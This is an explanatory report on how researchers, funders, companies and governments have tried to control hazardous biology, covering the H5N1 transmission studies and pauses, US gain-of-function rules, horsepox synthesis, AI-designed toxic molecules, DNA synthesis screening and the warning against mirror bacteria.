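H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it. Nearly all of them caught it from birds, because the virus does not pass easily from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each reported making a virus derived from H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, funded both studies.

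Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, read both and recommended leaving out some details. On 20 December 2011 the government asked the journals to publish only the main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The journals were willing to do so if someone found a way to get the details to scientists who needed them.

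The board wanted to withhold hazardous details while letting everyone know about the hazard. Opponents thought this would fail on both counts, because a competent virologist could work out the missing methods, and people tracking bird flu in the wild needed the full results to recognise a dangerous strain. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full once public messaging issues had been dealt with. In March the board considered revised versions and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both had been published by the end of June.

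The Dutch government used a law against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to demand that Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing. Engel-Glatter and Ienca write in *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research* (2017) that nobody had used the law on a scientific paper before. Fouchier applied under protest, and his employer later challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. By then the paper was out and his credit for it was secure, so a belief in open publication, or worry about the next paper, explains the lawsuit better than a wish to be first.

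### The pause that researchers chose

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research that would lead to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with the ones they already had. They did not offer to delay the two papers. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) mentions that the plan drew partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s.

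Berg and his colleagues had stopped because they thought the hazard might be real. The flu researchers, by contrast, assured the public that highly trained people had done the work in secure facilities, attributed the controversy to a "perceived fear" of an accident, and said they wanted time to explain the benefits. Fouchier acknowledged in an interview that they also worried that a government might stop such research. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. The pause is therefore weak evidence that the researchers themselves thought the experiments too dangerous, and fairly good evidence that they expected legislation or a funding ban.

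The researchers also lost little scientific credit by stopping. The two most contested studies were finished and under review, and many of their competitors had signed the same letter. As in 1974, a researcher who stopped could expect rivals to stop too.

The WHO meeting in February recommended continuing the pause until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work, and the researchers agreed. By October their leaders wanted to end it. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (2012), Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued that it was unreasonable to wait until every country had decided, though they accepted that nobody should restart in a country that had yet to decide. In January 2013, a year into a moratorium planned for 60 days, they and their co-signers declared it over, saying that some countries had met its aims and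 others were close to doing so (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*). Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research* (2013), also dates the end of the moratorium to that month.

There is no public record of anyone breaking the pause. Funders deserve some of the credit, because the NIH and other US agencies had promised on the first day to observe it as well. In 2013, the US health department began to review each H5N1 gain-of-function proposal individually as a condition of US funding.

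### The Cambridge Working Group and Scientists for Science

The debate shifted from terrorism to accidents in the summer of 2014. Within a few weeks, it emerged that staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had mishandled anthrax and sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and that forgotten vials of smallpox had been sitting in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In July, a group of scientists and public health experts, which became known as the Cambridge Working Group, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a quantitative and credible assessment of the risks and benefits. Within weeks, other researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, responded under the name Scientists for Science that scientists could study dangerous pathogens safely and that society needed them to.

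The Cambridge group's best argument was about the size of the worst case. An ordinary laboratory infection harms one worker and perhaps a few contacts, but a new flu virus that spreads easily could reach a large part of the world's population. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a founder of the group, and the physician Thomas Inglesby put numbers on this later in 2014. Records from American high-containment laboratories suggested about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. They put the chance that one infected worker would set off widespread transmission at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives

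0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012,

or between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 800 for each year that a laboratory does the work. If a pandemic killed two million people, which is mild by their reckoning, even the lower probability would mean 200 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier replied that general accident records were a poor guide to the risk in his own laboratory, which had extra barriers, specially trained staff and vaccination. Allowing for each safeguard, he calculated that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory far less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate was more than a million times higher. They may have overestimated the risk in Rotterdam, because the American records include laboratories with weaker precautions than Fouchier's. But his estimate deserves much less confidence than theirs. A probability that small is believable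 only if the safeguards work as designed and do not fail together, and the accidents of 2014 happened in well-funded institutions where people had not followed procedures.

Scientists for Science had a stronger argument about benefits. They said that bird flu was already circulating and mutating in nature, and that requiring a full calculation in advance would rule out much of basic science, because nobody could foresee which experiment would prove useful. Fouchier and colleagues had argued more specifically in 2012 that the papers helped with surveillance and the choice of vaccines by showing that H5N1-type viruses could adapt to mammals and that wild viruses already carried some of the relevant changes. The Cambridge group answered that safer experiments could supply much of the same knowledge, and that if the benefits were that hard to predict, they were a poor reason to accept a risk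 to people who had never agreed to it.

Both groups consisted largely of academics, so sector does not explain which side people took. Whether a halt threatened their own research may explain more. Lipsitch studied epidemics and did not make viruses more transmissible, whereas a halt would have closed projects in Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. The pattern is loose, though, because many virologists who did no such experiments also joined Scientists for Science. Another possible explanation is that people who work with a virus every day know more about containing it.

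### The pauses that funders imposed

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible between mammals, and asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had made exceptions for 10 of them.

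| Pause | Who decided | Work covered | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | 39 flu researchers | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, whoever paid | The researchers declared it over |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | The White House | US-funded work on influenza, SARS and MERS | The NIH lifted it when new review rules were ready |
| From May 2025 | The US president | US-funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" | Agencies must first issue guidance and set up a review board |

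Researchers ended the first pause themselves once they judged that its conditions had been met. They could not end the second, a funding pause that lasted three times as long, but it affected only researchers who depended on American money. Engel-Glatter and Ienca observe that new gain-of-function studies kept appearing during it, although some of the work may have been done before it began.

During the pause the NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for the kind of risk assessment that the Cambridge group had requested. The advisory board then concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. Under the rules that followed in 2017, a health department panel reviewed proposals for work likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen before the NIH could fund them. The panel approved projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's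 laboratories, and the public learned of the approvals from journalists in 2019.

Most other review before then had relied on scientists, journals and funders to notice risky work, and they hardly ever did. According to figures Rappert collected, three of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals went to additional security review. The publisher of *Nature* received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, identified 28 as having dual-use potential and rejected none for that reason. Dangerous papers may be that rare, but reviewers who share an author's training and curiosity may also miss hazards, even when they have no commercial interest.

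The Covid-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan led the White House to tighten the rules in May 2024. The new policy brought more studies under special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Lipsitch gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the New York Times that it was much clearer than the old guidance, but said he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

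The NIH planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to replace it and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. The NIH ended support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest.

### The 2026 policy

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist immunity or treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. The policy covers all pathogens, whereas earlier rules worked from lists. Research that only might produce one of the outcomes can go ahead if an independent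 board finds that it falls outside the ban.

Researchers still make the first judgement about their own proposals, and in Rappert's figures they seldom flagged anything at this step. The board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher who finds that a project has become banned research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report such work can lose current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Five years without federal money would close many academic laboratories, so the rule relies on researchers' need for grants to make them comply, whatever they think of the hazard.

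Even some supporters of stricter control doubt that it will work well. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes Lipsitch, now at Stanford, who thought agencies could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". A Chinese-language report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. The pause was meant for potential pandemic viruses, but about half of these projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

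NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued in July, keeps those projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The policy gave agencies until mid-October to create the review board and until mid-November to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. NIH is also rewriting the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from recombinant DNA to all biohazards, with fewer formalities for low-risk work. The comment period closed in October.

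### How far the rules reach private money

The 2026 policy works through federal funding, so it does not prohibit any work at privately funded laboratories. Its drafters concede in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take further legislation.

The policy indirectly reaches some privately funded research. A university or company that receives federal life sciences money must check all its research, including projects that a foundation or investor pays for, against the policy's definitions and report any qualifying projects to its main federal funder every year. The policy "strongly encourages" it to stop the dangerous ones. An organisation with no federal money faces only a recommendation, but ignoring it could count against a later application for a grant or contract. Purely computational research, such as designing a new agent in software,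 is outside the ban unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Separate federal regulations on listed pathogens bind private laboratories, but they mainly govern who may hold those pathogens and under what security.

This is much the same gap that left Genentech outside the NIH guidelines in 1976. The gap has mattered less for influenza because few investors would pay to make a virus more dangerous.

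### What other life scientists thought

Engel-Glatter and Ienca interviewed 19 microbiologists, virologists and cell biologists at Swiss academic institutions between October 2012 and February 2013, mostly during influenza researchers' self-imposed pause. Seventeen generally favoured regulating dual-use research and two opposed it. Of the ten who said how they would regulate it, five preferred to work through grant agencies, three preferred an independent advisory board, and only one chose government intervention.

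They were less willing to restrict publication. Most opposed removing the methods from the H5N1 papers, and one called it "a really, really weak measure". Several said nobody could or should stop science. They also worried about paperwork and whether any sanction would work, and one asked whether a university would really sack a professor who might win a Nobel Prize.

These answers suggest more support for oversight than earlier studies found, but the sample was small, and people who volunteer for an interview on biosecurity may care more about it than their colleagues do. More importantly, none of the 19 did gain-of-function research. Almost all had given no thought to how their own work might be misused, usually because they considered their pathogen or project harmless. One recognised the dual-use potential of their work only during the interview. People find it easy to support regulation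 that they expect to apply to somebody else, and the interviews cannot show how many would have supported it if it meant losing their own grants.

### Which motives the record shows

The best-documented motive for the 2012 pause is a wish to protect the research from outside control, because Fouchier admitted to it at the time. His and Kawaoka's reasons for doing the experiments and wanting to resume them are less clear.

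The researchers' stated reason was public health, and there is no good reason to doubt their sincerity. They defended it for years, and the heads of the NIH and its infectious disease institute publicly agreed that understanding how flu viruses become pandemic threats was vital. But scientists who need grants have to claim a benefit whether or not it motivates them. One of the Swiss interviewees said that when some people write a proposal, "of course they say it's the most important topic on earth". Fouchier and colleagues acknowledged that the research might have no immediate application and that basic knowledge accumulates gradually, which is also how someone driven by curiosity would defend it.

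Many of the interviewees thought that Fouchier had sensationalised his results to attract attention. In 2011 he told a reporter that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In 2012, while regulators were deciding what to do, he stressed that ferrets infected through the air had not died of it. The change in emphasis could mean that he wanted recognition first and permission later, or that he was correcting exaggerated press reports. Some of his critics also competed with virologists like him for funding and attention.

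Two groups reached the same result within months of each other, which looks like a race for priority, though both could have chosen the problem because it was important and newly possible. Curiosity is the motive with the least evidence. Neither group's leader is on record saying anything like Oppenheimer's "technically sweet", and a researcher who was only curious could have accepted redacted papers, since he already knew the answer. The fight over publication makes more sense if the researchers also wanted credit, believed that others needed the details, or both.

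Many of their peers thought these laboratories were not cautious enough, even though they had no product to sell. Academic scientists proposed the experiments, public officials funded them, and outside alarm did most to stop them. This counts against the idea that money is the main source of recklessness, but it does not show that a company would have behaved better with the same virus. A company would probably never have made the virus, because it could not have sold the result.

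## Companies deciding what to publish and whom to supply in biology

A company has little reason to make flu more dangerous, but it may pay for risky research that could lead to a vaccine. By the summer of 2016, David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, had built a horsepox virus using about $100,000 worth of DNA from a commercial supplier. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a small New York company, funded the work. The journal *PLOS ONE* published the method in January 2018.

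Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the smallpox virus. Critics feared that a published method for building horsepox would make it easier to recreate smallpox.

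### What Tonix stood to gain

Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, believed that the original smallpox vaccine came from horsepox and that a vaccine based on horsepox might have fewer side effects than later ones. Koblentz (2018) reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* that Tonix told investors about two ways to profit. The first was to win a priority review voucher, which the US government awards for approved products against certain security threats. A voucher cuts the official review of another drug from about ten months to six. Companies can sell their vouchers, and Tonix cited past sales of up to $125 million. The second was to sell the vaccine candidate to a larger company.

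Koblentz thought neither plan was likely to succeed. The government already had large stocks of smallpox vaccine and had said it did not want to pay for a new kind. The voucher scheme was also due to expire in October 2023, before most vaccines begun in 2017 could be ready. He was right about the timing. Infection Control Today (2026) describes the vaccine as still investigational, with mpox now a target as well. But a small company can raise money long before it has a product, and Lederman told NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) that the voucher was "something that investors understand".

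The best evidence that commerce influenced the research is Evans's reason for not pursuing an existing virus sample. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had horsepox collected from Mongolian horses in 1976. Evans, who learned of this in 2014, told NPR that the CDC would have supplied it for research. He did not pursue it because he worried that some forgotten restriction might later stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. The published paper nevertheless described the only known specimen as "unavailable for investigation". Lederman said he had not known that the sample was available and would not have wanted to build the virus if he had. Evans attributed this to confusion that was "probably my fault".

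If both accounts are accurate, Evans protected Tonix's commercial interests without being told to. He consulted for the company but said he would gain nothing personally from sales of the vaccine. A comparison of sectors would count him as an academic, even though he had a business reason for not using the natural virus.

Evans had other reasons too. He told a WHO committee that he wanted to show that a poxvirus could be recreated in practice, and he told NPR that "someone had to bite the bullet and do this". These remarks suggest that he wanted to settle a scientific question, and perhaps to be the one who settled it.

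### The dispute over publishing the method

Several scientists wrote to *PLOS ONE* urging it not to publish the horsepox paper. One was Thomas Inglesby, who had worked with Lipsitch on the risks of influenza experiments. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018), he argued that Tonix could have studied the virus as a vaccine without publishing how to make it. He also argued that showing the synthesis was possible did not justify the experiment, because the same reasoning could be used to defend creating almost any new danger. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, objected that people with a financial interest were driving the decision. He thought it reasonable to ask the journal to hold back details while others discussed them.

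Tonix had a commercial reason to publish. Lederman said that without a paper the company had no way to communicate with investors and partners, and that a patent application would make the work public anyway. The need for capital therefore favoured releasing hazardous detail, though people often worry that companies will hide hazards. Academic incentives can have the same effect. Fouchier and Kawaoka, who had no such product to sell, had also wanted to publish in full.

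At least one other journal had raised biosecurity concerns when it rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* sent the paper to a small committee that screened submissions for possible misuse. The chair, a poxvirus expert, knew Evans well. The committee consulted no outside security experts and decided that the scientific value outweighed the concerns. Its members were well qualified to judge how new the method was, but not how likely anyone was to misuse it.

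Noyce and Evans (2018) defended their paper on three main grounds in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*. They said talented scientists could already work out how to make the virus from earlier papers, though few people had the necessary training and facilities. They expected better ways of building viruses to help with vaccines and cancer treatments. They had also obtained their university's approval and a legal review, and four Canadian federal agencies had evaluated the paper at their request. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, likewise concluded that the paper made no major difference to the likelihood of smallpox returning. He had been the paper's academic editor at *PLOS ONE*, so he was also defending his own decision. But Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told NPR that the paper contained things he would not have known how to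 do.

The first two points are hard to combine. If the paper taught specialists little, withholding parts of it would have done medicine little harm, but if it taught them a lot, it might also have helped someone dangerous. The approvals are only modest reassurance because, as Koblentz points out, neither American nor Canadian oversight of dual-use research applied. Tonix was exempt from the American rules because it received no federal research money, and Koblentz warns that scientists planning controversial work could seek private funding to avoid those rules.

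Evans was a member of the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but the committee did not learn about the virus until November 2016, after he had made it. He had told a separate WHO group in 2015 that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in synthesising a poxvirus. The WHO removed him from the committee in 2017, when he declared his relationship with Tonix.

### A drug discovery company tests its own software

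Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. The Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory invited the company to speak at a security conference about how such technology could be misused. To prepare, Fabio Urbina and the chief executive, Sean Ekins, tested whether their drug-design software could design poisons. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. They included the nerve agent VX and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX.

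Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors reported this in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) makes clear that nobody had made any of the molecules. The four researchers disclosed the hazard and the size of the result, but shared details of the method only with the journal's reviewers. Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, add that the Spiez Laboratory approved the paper before submission, and that the editor and reviewers cut more after the authors had censored it themselves.

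They also stopped the research early. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line simply by running the program. They decided not to narrow down the list, let alone test anything on it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, objected that what looks possible in theory often fails in practice, and that regulation could be premature without better evidence. She may be right, but settling the matter would take evidence that the company was right not to produce.

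"The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote of misuse, although the company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins and Ekins had spent nearly three decades in drug discovery. Their motives can hardly explain why they took no precautions in those years, because they saw nothing to be cautious about. In the earlier arithmetic on a pause, their estimate of the harm, H, was close to zero. Most of the Swiss biologists whom Engel-Glatter and Ienca interviewed had given just as little thought to misuse of their own work. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans (who was not involved in the horsepox work) argues that scientists are neither trained nor rewarded for considering misuse, and that this company found the problem only because it happened to receive an invitation.

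Publishing the warning turned out well for the company. Its staff briefed the White House, and Ekins's slides record that companies, institutes and government bodies got in touch about collaborations and "business ideas". The company could not have counted on this, since news that its software could design nerve agents might have scared partners away. But it did not have to withdraw a product or turn down a sale, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would have done if caution had meant losing money. The company is also less purely commercial than it sounds, having received more than $16 million in public money by 2023, mostly from federal agencies, according to NC State's *Collaborations Pharmaceuticals Uses AI to Solve Biotech Challenges* (2023). Ekins later asked whether the warning should have been published at all.

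### DNA suppliers that turn customers away

DNA suppliers make genetic sequences to order and post them to customers. Caution loses them money, because each order they refuse is a lost sale. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which made the potential for misuse obvious. Private organisations wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and suppliers formed consortia to share it (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The US government issued its first guidance in 2010, and compliance was voluntary.

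The main consortium is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, whose members agree to follow the same screening procedure. Software compares each ordered gene with a database of regulated pathogens and toxins, and trained staff examine any match. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If it isn't satisfied, it refuses the order and may tell the authorities. No law requires suppliers to join, and the consortium has no power over companies that stay out.

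The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes, though this is often reported as 80% of orders. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures could be right, since a few large companies may make most of the DNA, and some suppliers may screen without advertising it. But someone who wants to cause harm needs only one supplier that does not screen, so the number of such suppliers matters more than their market share.

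Secrecy about screening can be a precaution. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out goals for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and they want would-be attackers to be unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This secrecy makes sense, but it also makes it harder for the public to check companies' claims.

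Screening is meant to stop dangerous customers and is a poor way to stop unwise research. A commercial supplier filled the horsepox order for a university virologist working on a vaccine, the kind of customer suppliers expect to serve.

### The Microsoft-led study

In October 2025 researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of known toxins that screening software often missed. Before publishing, they had worked privately with the software's developers for months so that it could be updated. The updated software caught considerably more of the altered toxins but still missed some.

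The team published the general finding and restricted the sensitive data and code. Scientists who want them must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit organisation in Geneva, which checks who they are and why they are asking. No such arrangement was ready during the 2011 dispute over the bird flu papers.

Microsoft does not depend on selling DNA, so its researchers could expose the weakness without losing orders. The suppliers had more to lose from bad publicity, but they could also present the updates as an improvement. Giving them time to fix the weakness before announcing it publicly probably made cooperation easier.

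### Legal duties in 2026

American screening rules now have penalties, but they depend on federal research money. A 2024 framework told federally funded institutions to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its main requirements:

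- Institutions with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must screen nearly all orders (anything of 50 or more genetic letters), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Government testers will check the screening software and try to get past it, so suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves.

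The policy takes full effect in October 2027. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

Privately funded laboratories and their suppliers are exempt from screening rules, as they are from the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would extend screening duties, but neither had become law when NTI published its analysis on 12 November. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discuss similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union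 and New Zealand. They suggest that American rules could spread screening abroad if foreign suppliers had to screen in order to sell in the United States.

### When profit favours caution

Fear of ruin may be too weak a reason on its own for DNA suppliers to screen voluntarily, though it is a common and plausible explanation. After a single disaster, a supplier's records could connect it to the DNA, and the lawsuits and lost customers that followed would ruin it.

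Suppose a supplier is worth $100 million and, without screening, has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling a disaster that bankrupts it. (These numbers are invented.) The owners' expected loss is

0.0001 × $100 million = $10,000 a year.

If the disaster would cost everyone else $100 billion, the expected public loss is $10 million a year. Screening that removed the risk for $500,000 a year would be a very good deal for the public but a poor one for the owners, who cannot lose more than the company is worth. A founder with everything invested in the business might still pay for it, but an investor with small stakes in fifty companies would have less reason to.

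Competition weakens the incentive further. Screening requires software, trained staff and sometimes a delay, so a rival that skips it can charge less. Noyce and Evans noted in 2018 that gene synthesis had become about 250 times cheaper in ten years. Biologists' pay has not fallen to match, so human checks probably make up a larger share of the price than they used to. According to NTI, the new American policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

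Many large suppliers screen anyway. Their main customers include universities and drug companies, which have reputations to protect, and a disaster involving any one supplier could bring strict rules for all suppliers. Genentech and Eli Lilly had a similar reason to follow the recombinant DNA guidelines when Congress was considering laws. Some managers presumably also do not want to help a murderer, regardless of the effect on profits.

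Tonix had less to fear from publishing than a DNA supplier has from selling, partly because harm from a paper is harder to trace. A supplier knows who bought each order, but nobody could easily prove that an attacker had learned something from a particular paper. Tonix could use the publication to attract investors at once, while any harm would be remote.

A legal duty can make caution affordable because competitors must pay for it too. This may explain why major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole national market, although established companies may also like rules that small newcomers find expensive. Mehta and Hopkins list regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, among the risks. Under the new policy, suppliers that sell only to private customers will keep their price advantage, because they can continue to skip the checks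 without losing any federally funded business.

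## Mirror life and heritable genome editing

Scientists have asked colleagues in their fields not to pursue two goals, mirror life and heritable genome editing. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and the request to give it up has no end date. When scientists made that request, mirror life was at least ten years away and had attracted research grants but no reported investors. Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. The main requests about it have been for a moratorium, most recently one of ten years. Companies developing related treatments joined in some of these requests, and several start-ups have since set out to do what a moratorium would forbid.

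### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. It could not evolve from ordinary bacteria because they would have to flip all their molecules at once, so someone would have to build it.

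In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned that these bacteria could infect people, animals and plants while escaping many of their defences. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. Experiments suggest that the body has trouble cutting up mirror proteins for its immune cells to inspect, and does not reliably make antibodies against them. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria could still feed themselves, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images and E. coli can grow on those alone. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species,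 including humans.

They did not think containment would solve the problem. A laboratory could design a mirror bacterium to need a nutrient that does not occur in nature, but once the organism existed, someone else could fairly easily remove that dependence. They recommended that funders refuse to pay for research aimed at making mirror bacteria, and that authorities stop anyone from producing a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

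Thomas Inglesby and David Relman had wanted *PLOS ONE* to hold back the horsepox method, but both were among the 38 who publicised the hazard of mirror life. Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times that a 299-page technical report accompanied the warning. Publishing the report was less risky than publishing the horsepox method, because no reader could yet build a mirror organism.

### What the researchers gave up and what they kept

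The warning describes earlier work towards mirror organisms as "driven by curiosity and plausible applications", and some of the people who did that work signed it. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay as two who had once hoped to help create mirror life, and says the signatories included recipients of a $3 million grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". Adamala had come to think the project feasible as well as dangerous. She told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that she could list the steps needed to build a mirror cell and that it was no longer science fiction.

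The conduct of the 38 signatories counts against the view that curiosity makes people reckless. By their own account, most of them at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, and changed their minds after studying the question. But researchers who saw the same evidence and still wanted to build a mirror cell would not have signed, so the signatures cannot show how many curious people would give up such a goal.

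The signatories also objected to almost none of the research that could lead to mirror bacteria. They asked for no new restrictions on making individual mirror proteins or short pieces of mirror DNA, and they wanted most research on building ordinary cells from scratch to continue. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because they break down slowly in the body. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 signatories, co-founded the mirror-protein company SynX Therapeutics, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. The company benefits if the public sees mirror molecules as useful and only mirror bacteria as dangerous. The distinction is still sound, because mirror molecules, unlike bacteria, cannot reproduce or evolve.

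Most of the researchers' loss lay far in the future. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health in 2025, thought that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away. Suppose that a laboratory had a 5% chance of being the first to make one in 20 years' time, and that it discounted future rewards at 5% a year. (These numbers are invented.) The prospect would be worth

0.05 ÷ 1.05²⁰ ≈ 0.019,

or about 2% of the prize. A researcher could give that up without much regret, especially as rivals were giving it up too, and the warning itself brought its authors a good deal of credit. The loss to curiosity may have been larger, because if nobody ever builds a mirror cell, nobody will find out whether it works.

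The early date was deliberate. The immunologist Mark Davis, another of the 38, told his university's news service (Stanford, 2024), "Let's not go there." He argued that scientists could prevent mirror life completely by thinking about it while it was still far off.

### Objections and the search for a dividing line

Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He sees a greater threat in drug-resistant germs that evolve naturally or jump from animals to people.

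Adamala and colleagues had anticipated the point about antibiotics. Drugs might save some patients, but nobody could treat every crop and wild animal. The immune evidence is harder to settle. A response to a short chain does not show that the body could clear a whole living bacterium, and nobody can test that without making one. Perrin's objections do not defeat the case against building a mirror bacterium, because there is so little to gain from one and the harm could be irreversible if he is wrong. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, is offering grants for safer experiments on how the immune system responds to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work.

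A more practical dispute concerns the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the structures in cells that assemble proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror drugs easier to manufacture. It would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre, would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Oehm thinks the line should fall well short of the final danger. In September 2025, Ting Zhu asked in the title of a *Nature* commentary whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop. The blog post *Mirror Life* (2025) lists this commentary and another article on the dispute from the same week. Several groups are already trying to make ribosomes for other purposes, so a rule against mirror ones could restrict research that people want to do now.

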